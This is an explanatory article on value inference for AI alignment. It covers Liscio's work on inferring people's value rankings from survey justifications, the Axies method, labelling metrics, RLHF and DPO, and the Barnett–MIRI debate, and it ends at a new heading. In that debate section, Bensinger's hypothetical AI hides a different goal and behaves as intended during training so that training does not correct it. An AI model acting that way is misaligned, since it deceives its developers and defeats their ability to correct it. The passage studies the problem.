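# Inferring Human Values from Language for Value Alignment

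## What value inference is and what it works from

Value inference is the task of working out what matters to a person, and in what order, from what that person does and says. It is part of value alignment, the problem of building AI agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) whose behaviour accords with human values. People differ in their values, so engineers cannot give every agent the same fixed set. In *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) therefore call value inference a prerequisite for systems that align with the people who use them. Enrico Liscio and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have described the task most fully. They infer values mainly from language, specifically the reasons people give for their choices.

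### Values, preferences and value systems

A value is an abstract motivation, such as freedom, fairness or safety, that guides a person's opinions and actions. Liscio's doctoral dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence* (2024), uses the dispute over face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. People can disagree about whether masks should be mandatory because they rank freedom and safety differently, even if neither side rejects the other's value. A person's value preferences are the relative importance they give to different values. A value system is the set of relevant values together with one person's ranking of them, so two people can hold the same values and still have different value systems.

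The ranking can also change within one person. Someone who generally puts freedom before safety may reverse the order during a pandemic. Liscio therefore ties each value system to a context, meaning the decision or situation in which the person interprets and ranks the values. Psychologists tend to stress stability instead. Schwartz (2022), summarising his theory of basic values, says a defining feature of values is that they transcend particular actions and situations, unlike norms and attitudes. But he also holds that a value influences action only when it is relevant in the context and important to the person, which brings the two positions closer. If rankings are stable, an agent could learn a person's value system once, but if they change with the context, it has to infer the system again for each new kind of decision.

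Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, but notice them when an action would serve one cherished value at the expense of another. An agent can therefore learn more about someone's values from choices that involve such a trade-off than from easy ones.

### Two lists of values

Two lists from psychology recur in work on values in text, and they were built for different purposes. Schwartz wanted a comprehensive set of basic values that people in every society recognise and that would help explain decisions, attitudes and behaviour. His 1992 theory has ten values. He expects them to be universal because they help people cope with three requirements of human existence: meeting individuals' biological needs, coordinating social life, and ensuring the survival and welfare of groups.

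| Value | What a person who holds it seeks | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
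| Security | Safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independence of thought and action | Openness to change |

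The table lists the values in their order around a circle, which closes with self-direction next to universalism. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outer edge. Neighbouring values are compatible, in that an action that serves one tends to serve the other, while opposite values conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The mask dispute fits the first opposition quite well, since Schwartz's questionnaire treats freedom as a sign of self-direction, while safety belongs to security.

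*An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports findings from 82 countries that support the theory across cultures. It also reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities, even though the average priorities of most societies are similar. A society's average is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person values.

Schwartz described his circle of ten values as a continuum of motivations, like the continuum of colours, and called his division of it arbitrary. Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues divided the same circle into nineteen narrower values in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). Self-direction, for instance, became independence of thought and independence of action. The researchers tested the list with a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers distinguished all nineteen values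 and largely confirmed their predicted order.

The finer list is useful where a broad value combines two motives. In research on Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who cared about the stability of society tended strongly to think immigration had bad consequences, whereas concern for personal safety did not predict that view. The single label "security" would have covered both groups. A researcher who needs less detail can merge neighbouring values back into the original ten or the four broad groups.

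The other list comes from Moral Foundations Theory, with which Jesse Graham and other psychologists set out to take human morality apart. They proposed that people judge right and wrong on five innate scales instead of one, and compared the scales to taste receptors, which combine to produce the flavours we experience. Each foundation pairs a virtue with a vice:

- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
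- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
- purity and degradation

Graham and his colleagues used the foundations to help explain why conservatives and liberals in the United States disagree. Because the theory covers only morality, it leaves out novelty and pleasure, which Schwartz's list includes. Researchers who label text with the foundations may also need to separate the two halves of each pair. Liscio explains that one team did this when labelling a large collection of tweets, because a sentence about looking after one's children expresses care but not necessarily anything about harm.

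### From behaviour to a ranking

Neither list shows which values bear on a particular decision, or how a particular person ranks them. Liscio starts from the choices a person makes and the justifications they give in words for those choices. Choices alone leave a person's values unclear. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who installs solar panels. That person may have been motivated by sustainability, economic efficiency, both or neither, and a stated reason can narrow the possibilities.

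Inferring a value system from the evidence takes three steps. Value identification produces a list of the values relevant to the decision, and the same list is used for everyone the decision concerns. Value classification labels each justification with the values from the list that it expresses. Value preference estimation combines these labels with a person's choices to rank the values for that person.

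In a Dutch survey on lifting COVID-19 restrictions, for example, one participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again and wrote that loneliness and isolation were killing more people than the virus. Suppose the value list for this decision contains mental health and economic prosperity. A classifier, a program that assigns labels to text, should then label the sentence with mental health, although the writer never uses the phrase. If the same person decides against reopening businesses, the estimate of their values might rank mental health above economic prosperity. This ranking is less certain than the label, because a person can oppose reopening businesses for reasons unrelated to how much they value prosperity.

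An error in one step affects the steps after it. For example, a value missing from the list can't be labeled or ranked. Liscio imagines an agent that checks its conclusions with a citizen called Amber. If the inferred value system is wrong, the list may omit something she cares about, the classifier may have misread her justification, or she may disagree with the estimated ranking. The agent returns to a different step in each case.

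An earlier version of the framework, in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023), divided value inference into identification, estimation and aggregation. Aggregation means combining many individual value systems into one for society, and the result depends on the ethical principle used. A utilitarian consensus stays closest to the majority, while an egalitarian one minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied individual. Text classification was only a technique within estimation. The paper also used the example of Amber, but there her agent began its enquiry because her value system differed noticeably from society's.

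In the 2024 dissertation, Liscio made classification a separate step and ended the process with an estimate of the individual's values, leaving aggregation to a closing chapter titled "Beyond Value Inference". This makes errors easier to locate, because researchers can measure how often a program misclassifies a sentence separately from how well it ranks a person's values. Work on aggregation has continued. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) starts from the estimated value systems of 876 Dutch citizens and looks for several value systems that different groups of them could agree on, so that a municipality might offer different policies in different areas.

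### Surveys that collect choices and reasons

Those 876 citizens had taken part in a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a type of survey that collects choices and justifications together. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, describe it as a way to put citizens in the shoes of a policymaker. The organisers show each participant the options a government is considering, the expected effects of each, and a constraint that rules out choosing everything. In their example, four policies cost 5, 10, 15 and 20 million euros and the budget is 20 million. A participant could recommend the most expensive policy alone, or the 5 and 15 million policies together, or spend only part of the money. Participants can then explain their choices in writing.

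The constraint, whether money or something else, forces the kind of trade-off in which, according to Schwartz, people become aware of their values. Mouter and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method: participants study the information alone, without a chance to discuss it or ask questions, and some scholars doubt that people have settled preferences on unfamiliar policies before discussing them.

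PVE also has a separate purpose, which is to measure how people weigh the effects of policies. Mouter and colleagues analyzed the choices with an economic model and calculated, for example, that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under seventy as much as preventing 168 among people over seventy. This is a preference about outcomes. Liscio and his colleagues went further and inferred a ranking of abstract values, using data that others had collected.

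They worked with two Dutch surveys from the spring of 2020. In the COVID-19 survey, participants recommended which of eight lockdown measures the government should relax. Each option came with a projected increase in pressure on the health-care system, and participants could choose any combination that kept the total increase to 50% or less. Mouter and colleagues ran the survey in parallel with 3,358 members of a panel chosen to represent the Dutch population by age and gender, and with 26,293 volunteers. Together the participants wrote more than 100,000 justifications. The volunteers' recommendations implied an average increase in pressure of 32%, compared with 28% for the panel, so the results depended on who took part, even in a survey this large.

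The energy survey concerned future policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality where wind-energy projects had led to conflict with residents. First, 45 citizens drafted six policy options, and survey participants then divided 100 points among them and could give reasons (Itten and Mouter, 2022, *When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation*). The published article lists 1,356 participants, but the preprint lists 1,376, the number used in later work on value preferences. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 justified at least one choice, writing 3,229 justifications in all, so the points are the only evidence for more than a third of them.

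The participants were not typical of the municipality. About 62% had a high level of education, compared with 26% of residents, and only 26% were women. This matters a lot for estimating what the municipality as a whole values, but less for testing whether a method correctly infers an individual's values.

Dutch researchers still use the method. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) describes a PVE on the heat transition in a part of Utrecht, where residents divided 45 points among nine statements to show how important each was to them. Those who gave the most points to low costs for the end user later generally chose individual solutions, even though these cost more. An agent might well reach opposite conclusions about whether low costs came first for these residents, depending on whether it looked only at the points or only at the later choice.

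### Measuring agreement about labels

Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers usually test a classifier by comparing its labels with labels that people have given to the same texts. A common score for this is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It starts with two quantities for each value. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

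F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 50 of 100 justifications express safety and 10 express freedom. The classifier labels 50 texts as safety and gets 40 right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. It labels 5 texts as freedom and gets 3 right, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6, recall is 3/10, or 0.3, and F1 is 0.4. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, 0.6. Pooling all the labels before calculating F1 would have given about 0.75, because safety is more common and would have counted for more. Macro-F1 counts every value equally, so a classifier cannot score high by recognising only the values that people mention most.

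The human labels need a test as well. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people read 100 justifications and decide whether each one expresses safety. Both say yes to 10 and both say no to 80. On 5 texts only the first says yes, and on another 5 only the second does. They agree on 90 of the 100 texts, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each says yes to 15% of the texts, so two people who answered at random at those rates would agree 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative kappa means less than chance.

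When annotators often disagree about which values a text expresses, some of the classifier's apparent errors are labels that another careful reader would accept.

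## Why alignment is said to depend on inferring values

A misread justification matters for alignment only if an aligned agent has to infer values at all. Liscio and his colleagues hold that it does. Their case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People rank the same values differently.
2. One person's ranking changes with the context.
3. People seldom state their rankings, and often do not know them.
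4. So an agent whose job is to follow a particular person's values must infer them from what that person does and says.

The mask dispute illustrates the first two premises. The third is needed because an agent could otherwise simply ask people what they value. Liscio and colleagues argue that questionnaires often produce incomplete, hypothetical answers that don't match how people behave, and that many people can express their values only in a concrete situation. Their agents would therefore ask why someone upvoted a particular proposal, rather than how much they value freedom in general.

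The third premise also raises a problem for the method it supports, because if people are unaware of their values, the reasons they write down may leave those values out. Liscio accepts this and doubts that computation alone will give good estimates, so he wants agents to help people reflect on their values and discuss them with others. But some of the research that Liscio and colleagues cite treats deliberation as a process that forms values. An agent that helps Amber discover what she values may then be helping to decide it, and "inference" would not accurately describe that.

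The researchers are not entirely consistent about the second premise. Liscio and colleagues recommend values to policymakers partly because value preferences tend to be stable over time. In his dissertation, Liscio says these preferences change with the situation, the location and even the people someone is talking to. Both could be true if a ranking of values lasts for years within one kind of decision but differs between kinds. A survey on energy could then inform later energy policy but not lockdown policy. Either way, the conclusion does not need the second premise, which affects only how often an agent must repeat the inference.

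### Where the argument applies

The conclusion covers only agents whose job is to follow a particular person's values. A personal assistant is the clearest case. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a trip without saying how to travel. The train takes longer than the plane but pollutes less, so the right booking depends on whether this traveller cares more about sustainability or convenience. Researchers who build on Liscio's work are developing an application that helps diabetes patients change their behaviour. An agent faces much the same problem there, because it can hardly give a patient useful advice without some idea of what that patient would give up for better health.

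The argument also applies to public consultation, with a qualification. Officials could only count votes for each policy, which requires no inference about values, but Liscio and colleagues think that votes alone give a superficial picture. If officials know whether residents wanted solar subsidies for sustainability or to save money, they can use that knowledge in similar decisions later. This requires inference, but inference gives people a reason to misreport their values. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can change the result significantly when officials combine value systems on the egalitarian principle, which gives most weight to the most dissatisfied person.

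An agent that follows instructions needs to know much less about its user's values. If the user tells it to book the 9:40 train to Utrecht, it has to understand the conditions almost anyone would attach to that request, such as not buying extra tickets. It doesn't have to know whether the user ranks achievement above tradition. An agent that applies fixed rules may need to know even less. A program that refuses to release medical records without the patient's consent enforces a decision people have already made about privacy.

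The argument has little to do with the disasters that often motivate work on alignment. Liscio opens his dissertation with one of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent agent that uses up the planet's resources to make paperclips. Practically no one would choose that outcome, however they rank their values. To avoid it, an agent would need some grasp of what people in general care about, but would not need to know how each person ranks freedom and safety.

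Even for a personal assistant, the premises show only that the agent needs information about its user, not that this information must be a ranked list of named values.

### Training on preferences

Developers already shape the behaviour of language models without such a list. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these comparisons:

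P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a gap of 1 gives about 0.73. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model, and neither method requires anyone to name a value.

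If a model trained this way behaves well, its good behaviour did not require value inference. For a system that only has to behave in ways most people find acceptable, this objection seems essentially right to me, and Liscio's premises contain no answer to it.

The difficulty appears when people disagree because they rank values differently. Suppose 100 people compare two answers to a question about masks. Answer A puts safety first and 60 of them prefer it, while answer B puts freedom first and 40 prefer that. The reward model fits this split with a score gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If training works perfectly, the language model ends up with these odds of giving A instead of B:

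odds after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Developers choose β, which sets the strength of the penalty. If the model starts with even odds between the two answers and β is 0.1, training turns a 60–40 split in favour of A, the safety-first answer, into odds of about 58 to 1, so the model gives that answer 98% of the time. DPO aims at the same result. Setting β to 1 would restore the 60–40 split, but the model would then pick an answer without regard to who was asking.

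A developer could avoid the pooling by training a model on one person's comparisons. That person would have to make a great many, and the comparisons would still not show why they chose as they did. The solar panel example has the same problem, and there is a proof that choices cannot settle such questions without assumptions about how rational the chooser is.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives philosophical reasons for not treating preferences as a stand-in for values. Values have what philosophers call thick content. Calling an act cruel, for instance, both describes and condemns it, and a ranking of outcomes loses the description. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. A person torn between a career and a friendship may have no settled preference without being irrational, and a single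 score cannot represent this.

The second argument also counts against a strict ranking of values, since ranking freedom above safety assumes that the two are comparable. Liscio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using partial orders, which can leave a pair of values unranked. The two groups disagree more about the remedy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. A doctor, for example, can know that she must not lie about a diagnosis without knowing her patient's whole value system. The paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore supports the distinction between preferences and values, but not the claim that alignment generally requires an agent to infer each person's ranking of values.

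The better argument for naming values is that people can dispute them. If an agent tells Amber that she values economic efficiency more than sustainability, she can say that it is wrong, which she couldn't do if it gave her only a reward score of 0.41.

### Writing the principles in advance

A developer can also choose the values and write them down, without having to infer users' values. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. The model then compares further pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replace some of those made by people in training.

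Liscio replies that a value system fixed in advance would probably reflect only a small group of powerful people. This objection is about whose values the agent follows and doesn't address whether the method is feasible. Developers who write down their own values avoid inference but give up on following each user's values. If they instead want principles that the public would endorse, they have to find out what the public values, which means doing the inference themselves, once for everybody, rather than leaving it to the agent.

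Principles can also conflict. Suppose an agent is meant to respect people's choices and protect their health, and a patient with diabetes asks for a rich dessert recipe. If the developer has ranked health first, the agent follows that ranking. If the developer hasn't ranked the principles, the agent has to weigh them itself. The developer might add that the agent should consider what matters to this patient, but then the agent is inferring values again. Detailed rules would reduce such conflicts, but no developer can foresee every context.

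Written principles remove the need to infer a user's values where a limit should hold regardless of them. A ban on helping people build weapons, for example, should hold even for a user who values power highly. The argument that alignment depends on inferring values is more convincing for the many choices that such limits leave open.

### From what people value to what an agent ought to do

A correct account of someone's values does not show that an agent ought to act on them. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge this by placing the estimation of value preferences in descriptive ethics, which studies the principles that guide people, and distinguishing it from normative theories such as utilitarianism, which prescribe how people ought to behave. For example, an agent might estimate correctly that its user ranks power first, but more data about the user will not settle whether the agent should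 help the user control other people.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several things an agent could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. An agent may act differently depending on which it follows. Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles for alignment that people with widely differing moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. He does not think theorists must first discover the true morality.

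For a personal assistant, the missing normative premise is fairly modest. The premise could be that an agent acting on someone's behalf ought to serve that person's values, within limits that protect others. Most people expect something similar of a lawyer or a financial adviser. Once a developer accepts this premise, facts about the user's values help settle what the agent should do.

Public decisions need a more contentious premise, about how to combine different people's values. Even if 60% of citizens put safety first, someone still has to decide how much the other 40% should count before concluding that masks should be mandatory. Choosing between a utilitarian and an egalitarian way of combining value systems is a moral decision. Liscio and colleagues respond by requiring that people consent to the inference and have a way to dispute its results. These safeguards resemble the fair agreement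 Gabriel seeks. They make the inference more legitimate, but citizens could approve every step of it and still disagree about the policy.

### Recognising values and acting on them

An agent that has correctly inferred a person's values may still not follow them, even if everyone agrees that it should. A con artist, for example, can know exactly what his victim values and still cheat him. Value inference could therefore be necessary for some kinds of alignment without being sufficient for any.

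Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023) started a long dispute over how much of the alignment problem remains once a system can recognise human values. Barnett directed his argument at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for arguing that alignment is very difficult. He separated the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI care about maximising that function. He called the first problem value identification or value specification. It is much broader than Liscio's value identification, which only lists the values relevant to a decision.

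According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers used to present both problems as hard. He argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, showed that value specification was easier than they had thought, because it generally gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what its users meant. In a 2017 talk, Soares had illustrated the older worry with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

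Barnett argued that people could access what GPT-4 had learned about human values. A system that understands values might lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 would say whether an outcome was good or bad, so developers could use its successors' answers as the function they needed. He was not claiming that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. He relied on everyday experience with GPT-4 and reported no measured accuracy, although he offered to bet on his prediction.

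Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictive model from its preferences, and argued that the complexity of human wishes matters because all of it has to get into the preferences, and nobody has a straightforward way to put it there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but do not address the main obstacle. He conceded that MIRI had not foreseen GPT-4, and so had not worded its older explanations to prevent Barnett's reading.

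Soares set a different standard for solving value specification. He wrote that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning goals that would still lead to a good future if a very powerful system pursued them. An AI does not meet this standard by knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares denied that ordinary people can single out such goals directly, so an AI that matches their moral judgement cannot do it either. Careful people might manage it indirectly, by having the AI pursue whatever humans would want after reflection. But if developers had it rely on a model's imperfect picture of human reflection instead, small errors in that picture could lead to very different outcomes. Soares also thought that most of the difficulty in alignment is getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at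 all, rather than specifying the right one.

Bensinger based his answer mainly on the texts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers build an AI to produce smiles. It converses with them in fluent English and works out what they want, but it still pursues smiles, so misunderstanding cannot be the cause of the failure. Bensinger also asked what developers would gain by consulting an AI about human values when they could already consult a human. Barnett replied that having the function in a computer was considerably more useful, and later explained that it could supply the reward for training other systems. Bensinger granted that "value specification" was a confusingly vague term and that the cauldron might not have been a helpful example.

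The older writings offer some support to both sides. In an early abstract for *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares attributed the danger to a poor fit between human intentions and their formal specification, which fits Barnett's account. In a later version, he wrote that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act as they intended. Barnett also cites a page on Arbital, a website that explained problems in alignment. Its author imagined a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true values, and wrote that having one "probably solves the whole problem". That is hard to reconcile with the claim that MIRI saw only the AI's motivation as difficult, though a function that returns our true values is far more demanding than one that matches ordinary judgement.

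Barnett himself thought the history mattered less than the current arguments, where the disagreement is partly about training. Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but that nothing similar happens when it has the wrong preferences. Another commenter objected that developers can provide similar correction in training by rewarding good behaviour in as many examples as they like. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers train to fill the universe with diamonds, but that really wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds is the best way to get what it wants, it will act just like the AI the developers intended, so training will not correct it. A third participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and did not share them. Both sides expect good answers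 to ethical questions, so such answers cannot show which side is right.

Another commenter suggested that by human values Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked, while the MIRI researchers meant what people would want after an idealised process of reflection. Value inference from language aims at something much closer to Barnett's sense, but his function would still not be enough for a personal assistant, because it would approximate an average person's judgement and Amber's assistant needs to know Amber's.

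A ranking inferred from an energy survey would fall far short of Soares's standard. This matters little for a program that reports residents' values to a council, because people then decide what to do with the report. It is a more serious problem for an agent that acts directly on the ranking, which is one reason to look closely at experiments that use values to steer language models.

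## Identifying the values relevant to a decision

Before an agent can rank a person's values, someone has to decide which values to include. *What Values should an Agent Align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer et al., 2022) argues for writing a new list for each kind of decision rather than using Schwartz's ten values, which would be the simplest choice. It describes a method called Axies that helps a small group of people write such a list.

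### General and context-specific lists

A general list of values can include some that are irrelevant to a particular decision. For example, privacy matters when people decide what to share on social media, but physical health probably doesn't.

A word can also change its meaning from one decision to another. Privacy can mean being left alone or controlling who collects and shares information about you. Someone might care a lot about one and little about the other, so a ranking with privacy at the top is ambiguous until somebody defines the word. Liscio and colleagues therefore want every value on a list to have a definition written for its context.

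Liscio and colleagues also expect specific values to be more useful than general ones. An official planning a move to green energy could ask residents whether security matters more to them than self-direction, or whether landscape preservation matters more than energy independence. The researchers think residents would find the second question easier and the official would learn more from the answers. This is plausible, but the researchers call it a conjecture and did not ask residents such questions in their experiments.

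The main argument for using a general list of values, rather than writing a new one for an energy survey, for example, is that psychologists have already tested the general list across many cultures, and Schwartz's circle predicts which values will conflict.

A general list is also better for comparing people or decisions, because it uses the same values each time. If only the energy list contains landscape preservation and only the lockdown list contains mental health, nobody can tell whether a person ranks either value differently in the two decisions. Researchers can test Liscio's claim that people rank values differently in different contexts only on values that appear in both lists. The case for a specific list is strongest when an agent or official needs to understand one decision in detail.

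### Exploration: each annotator writes a list

Axies starts from a collection of opinions about the decision. People find it hard to think of relevant values in the abstract, so Axies shows them one opinion at a time and has them identify the value behind it. The result is a list of values, each with a name, keywords and a defining goal, which is a sentence explaining what it means to hold that value in this context.

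Liscio and colleagues tried the method on the justifications from the two Dutch surveys, 59,461 about lifting lockdown measures and 3,221 about energy policy. They machine-translated these into English because some annotators were not fluent in Dutch.

Nobody can read 59,461 opinions in one sitting, so a program looks for ones that differ from what the annotators have already seen. It uses a language model called Sentence-BERT to turn each opinion into a vector, in this case a list of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The program represents a value v in the same way, by adding the vectors M of its name and keywords and scaling the result to length one:

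M(v) = (M(name) + sum of M(keyword)) / length of (M(name) + sum of M(keyword))

It can then measure the distance between any two texts as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For each unread opinion o, it calculates

d(o) = the smallest distance from o to any opinion the group has seen, or to any value on this annotator's list

and shows the annotator the opinion with the largest d(o). Computer scientists call this farthest-first traversal.

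Suppose an annotator has read a complaint about loneliness in nursing homes and added the value mental health. Another complaint about isolation might be at a distance of 0.1 from what she has covered, and a remark about bankrupt cafés at 0.6. The program shows her the remark about cafés because it is farther away. Opinions her colleagues have read also count as covered, so the three rarely read the same material.

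After reading each opinion, the annotator can add a value, edit one already on her list, or move on. She can add a value even if the opinion doesn't name it. For each value she adds, the program suggests five keywords with similar meanings, using a model trained to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. If a value still seems vague, she can ask for unread opinions that are close to it.

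Each annotator decides when to stop, but is advised to continue until several new opinions in a row have led to no changes. To help her judge this, a chart shows a bar for every opinion she has read. The bar's length shows the distance d(o), and its colour shows what she did.

Because the program favours unusual opinions, a concern that only a few people mention has a good chance of reaching the list. This is useful if the aim is to leave nothing out, but a badly translated sentence can also look unusual and end up on the list. A value's presence on the list also doesn't show how many people hold it.

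### Consolidation: the group merges its lists

The annotators then meet to combine their lists. One group in the trial began with 35 values for the lockdown survey, which makes 595 possible pairs. The program shows the most similar pair first, since those two values are the most likely to be duplicates and every merger leaves fewer pairs to compare.

The person who wrote each value explains it to the others, and the program can bring back the opinions that prompted it. If the two values are the same, the group merges them. If they differ, the group can reword them to make the difference clearer or leave them as they are, in which case the program will not show the pair again. Annotators can also choose pairs themselves.

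The group stops when it thinks the list needs no more work. It then checks each value against Schwartz's description of values, leaving out his requirement that they transcend situations, and writes the defining goals. Neither phase has a numerical stopping rule, so two groups reading the same opinions could stop at different levels of detail.

Two groups of three annotators followed the procedure for both surveys. Individual sessions lasted just under 70 minutes on average, and the meetings took between 105 and 120 minutes. For the lockdown survey, the first group reduced its 35 values to 11 and the second reduced 32 to 9. For the energy survey, the groups reduced 40 values to 14 and 37 to 13. The table gives some of the results, with the defining goals paraphrased.

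| Survey | Group | Value | What holding it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 1 | Safety | Staying healthy and uninfected |
| Lockdown | 1 | Fairness | Having measures that apply to everyone, whatever their age or region |
| Lockdown | 2 | Economic security | Limiting the economic harm from the pandemic and the measures against it |
| Lockdown | 2 | Acceptance of misbehavior | Accepting that some people may not follow the measures |
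| Energy | 1 | Distributional justice | Sharing burdens and benefits fairly |
| Energy | 1 | Energy independence | Having a source of energy that does not depend on outside providers |
| Energy | 1 | Distrust | Not leaving the government and large companies in charge of solving citizens' problems |

The second group's energy list included nature and landscape, technical reliability, free market economy and inevitability.

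The definitions show how much context can narrow a word's meaning. Safety could cover crime or war, but here it means avoiding infection. Even within one context, though, the same word can be defined differently. Both groups put autonomy on their lockdown lists. The first defined it as deciding for yourself what you do, while the second added taking responsibility for your actions. A resident who wanted freedom from the rules without accepting the consequences would hold the first value but perhaps not the second.

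Some entries are hard to recognise as values. Feasibility, from the first lockdown list, means that policies are doable and effective. Almost everyone wants that, and people who disagree about whether a policy is feasible may disagree only about the facts. We would then learn little about a person's motivations from how they rank feasibility against fairness.

### Testing the lists

Liscio and colleagues first tested whether the lists were specific to their contexts. They mixed all 47 Axies values with Schwartz's ten and showed them in random order to two graduate students with a background in technology and policy-making. For each survey, the students rated each value from 1 to 5 on how much knowing citizens' preferences about it would help a policymaker.

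The values taken from each survey tended to get the highest ratings for that survey's decision. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, the probability that a value drawn from one list has a higher rating than a value drawn from another, minus the probability that it has a lower one. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that neither list tends to have higher ratings. Delta was 0.66 in favour of the lockdown values over Schwartz's for the lockdown decision, and 0.92 in favour of the energy values for the energy decision. Schwartz's values were rated no higher for the energy decision than values taken from the lockdown survey (a delta of 0.07).

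This is good evidence that general values can be uninformative about a narrow decision. But the test was quite easy for Axies to pass. Although the students did not know which list a value came from, a name like "energy independence" makes its context obvious, and both students had taken part in an earlier version of the experiment. With only two raters, individual results can also be odd. For example, "control", a value from the lockdown list, averaged below 3 for the lockdown decision and above 3 for the energy decision.

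The next experiment used 72 people recruited online, most of them in Europe, after the researchers excluded 43 others who failed attention checks. Each participant worked with one list of values. They rated how clear the values were and how easily they could tell pairs of them apart, then used the values to label opinions.

Schwartz's list was the clearest, with an average rating of 4.58 out of 5, according to Liscio's dissertation. The lockdown lists averaged 4.47 and 4.34, which was not significantly lower. The energy lists averaged 3.95 and 4.29, which was significantly lower than Schwartz's list. Distrust was the only Axies value with an average below 3, probably because its name does not suggest its definition. Participants could distinguish the values in all the lists about equally well.

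Schwartz's list lost its advantage when people used the lists to label opinions. For each list, three participants labelled each of 100 opinions per survey, choosing as many values as they thought applied. The lockdown opinions received 238 value labels from the first group's list, 172 from the second's and 113 from Schwartz's. List length does not explain this, since the second group's list had one value fewer than Schwartz's. Vocabulary may explain some of the difference, because the annotators took many keywords from the kind of opinions that participants then labelled.

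Participants also agreed more when they used the Axies lists. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Averaging the figures Liscio reports for individual values gives the following:

| Survey | Average kappa, Axies values | Average kappa, Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Energy | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The improvement is statistically significant, but agreement is still poor. Only 21 of the 47 Axies values reached the level of agreement that researchers call fair. Agreement was highest for economic security and landscape preservation, both at 0.63, and mental health reached 0.51. These are fairly concrete concerns that people tend to mention in recognisable words. On the first lockdown list, safety scored 0.08 and autonomy −0.07, so participants agreed about as much as chance would predict on the two values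 in Liscio's favourite example of a conflict. Some of these estimates are unreliable because participants rarely used the label, and trained annotators might do better. Still, labelling remains difficult even with a specific list, which matters to anyone training a classifier on the labels.

### Would another group write the same list?

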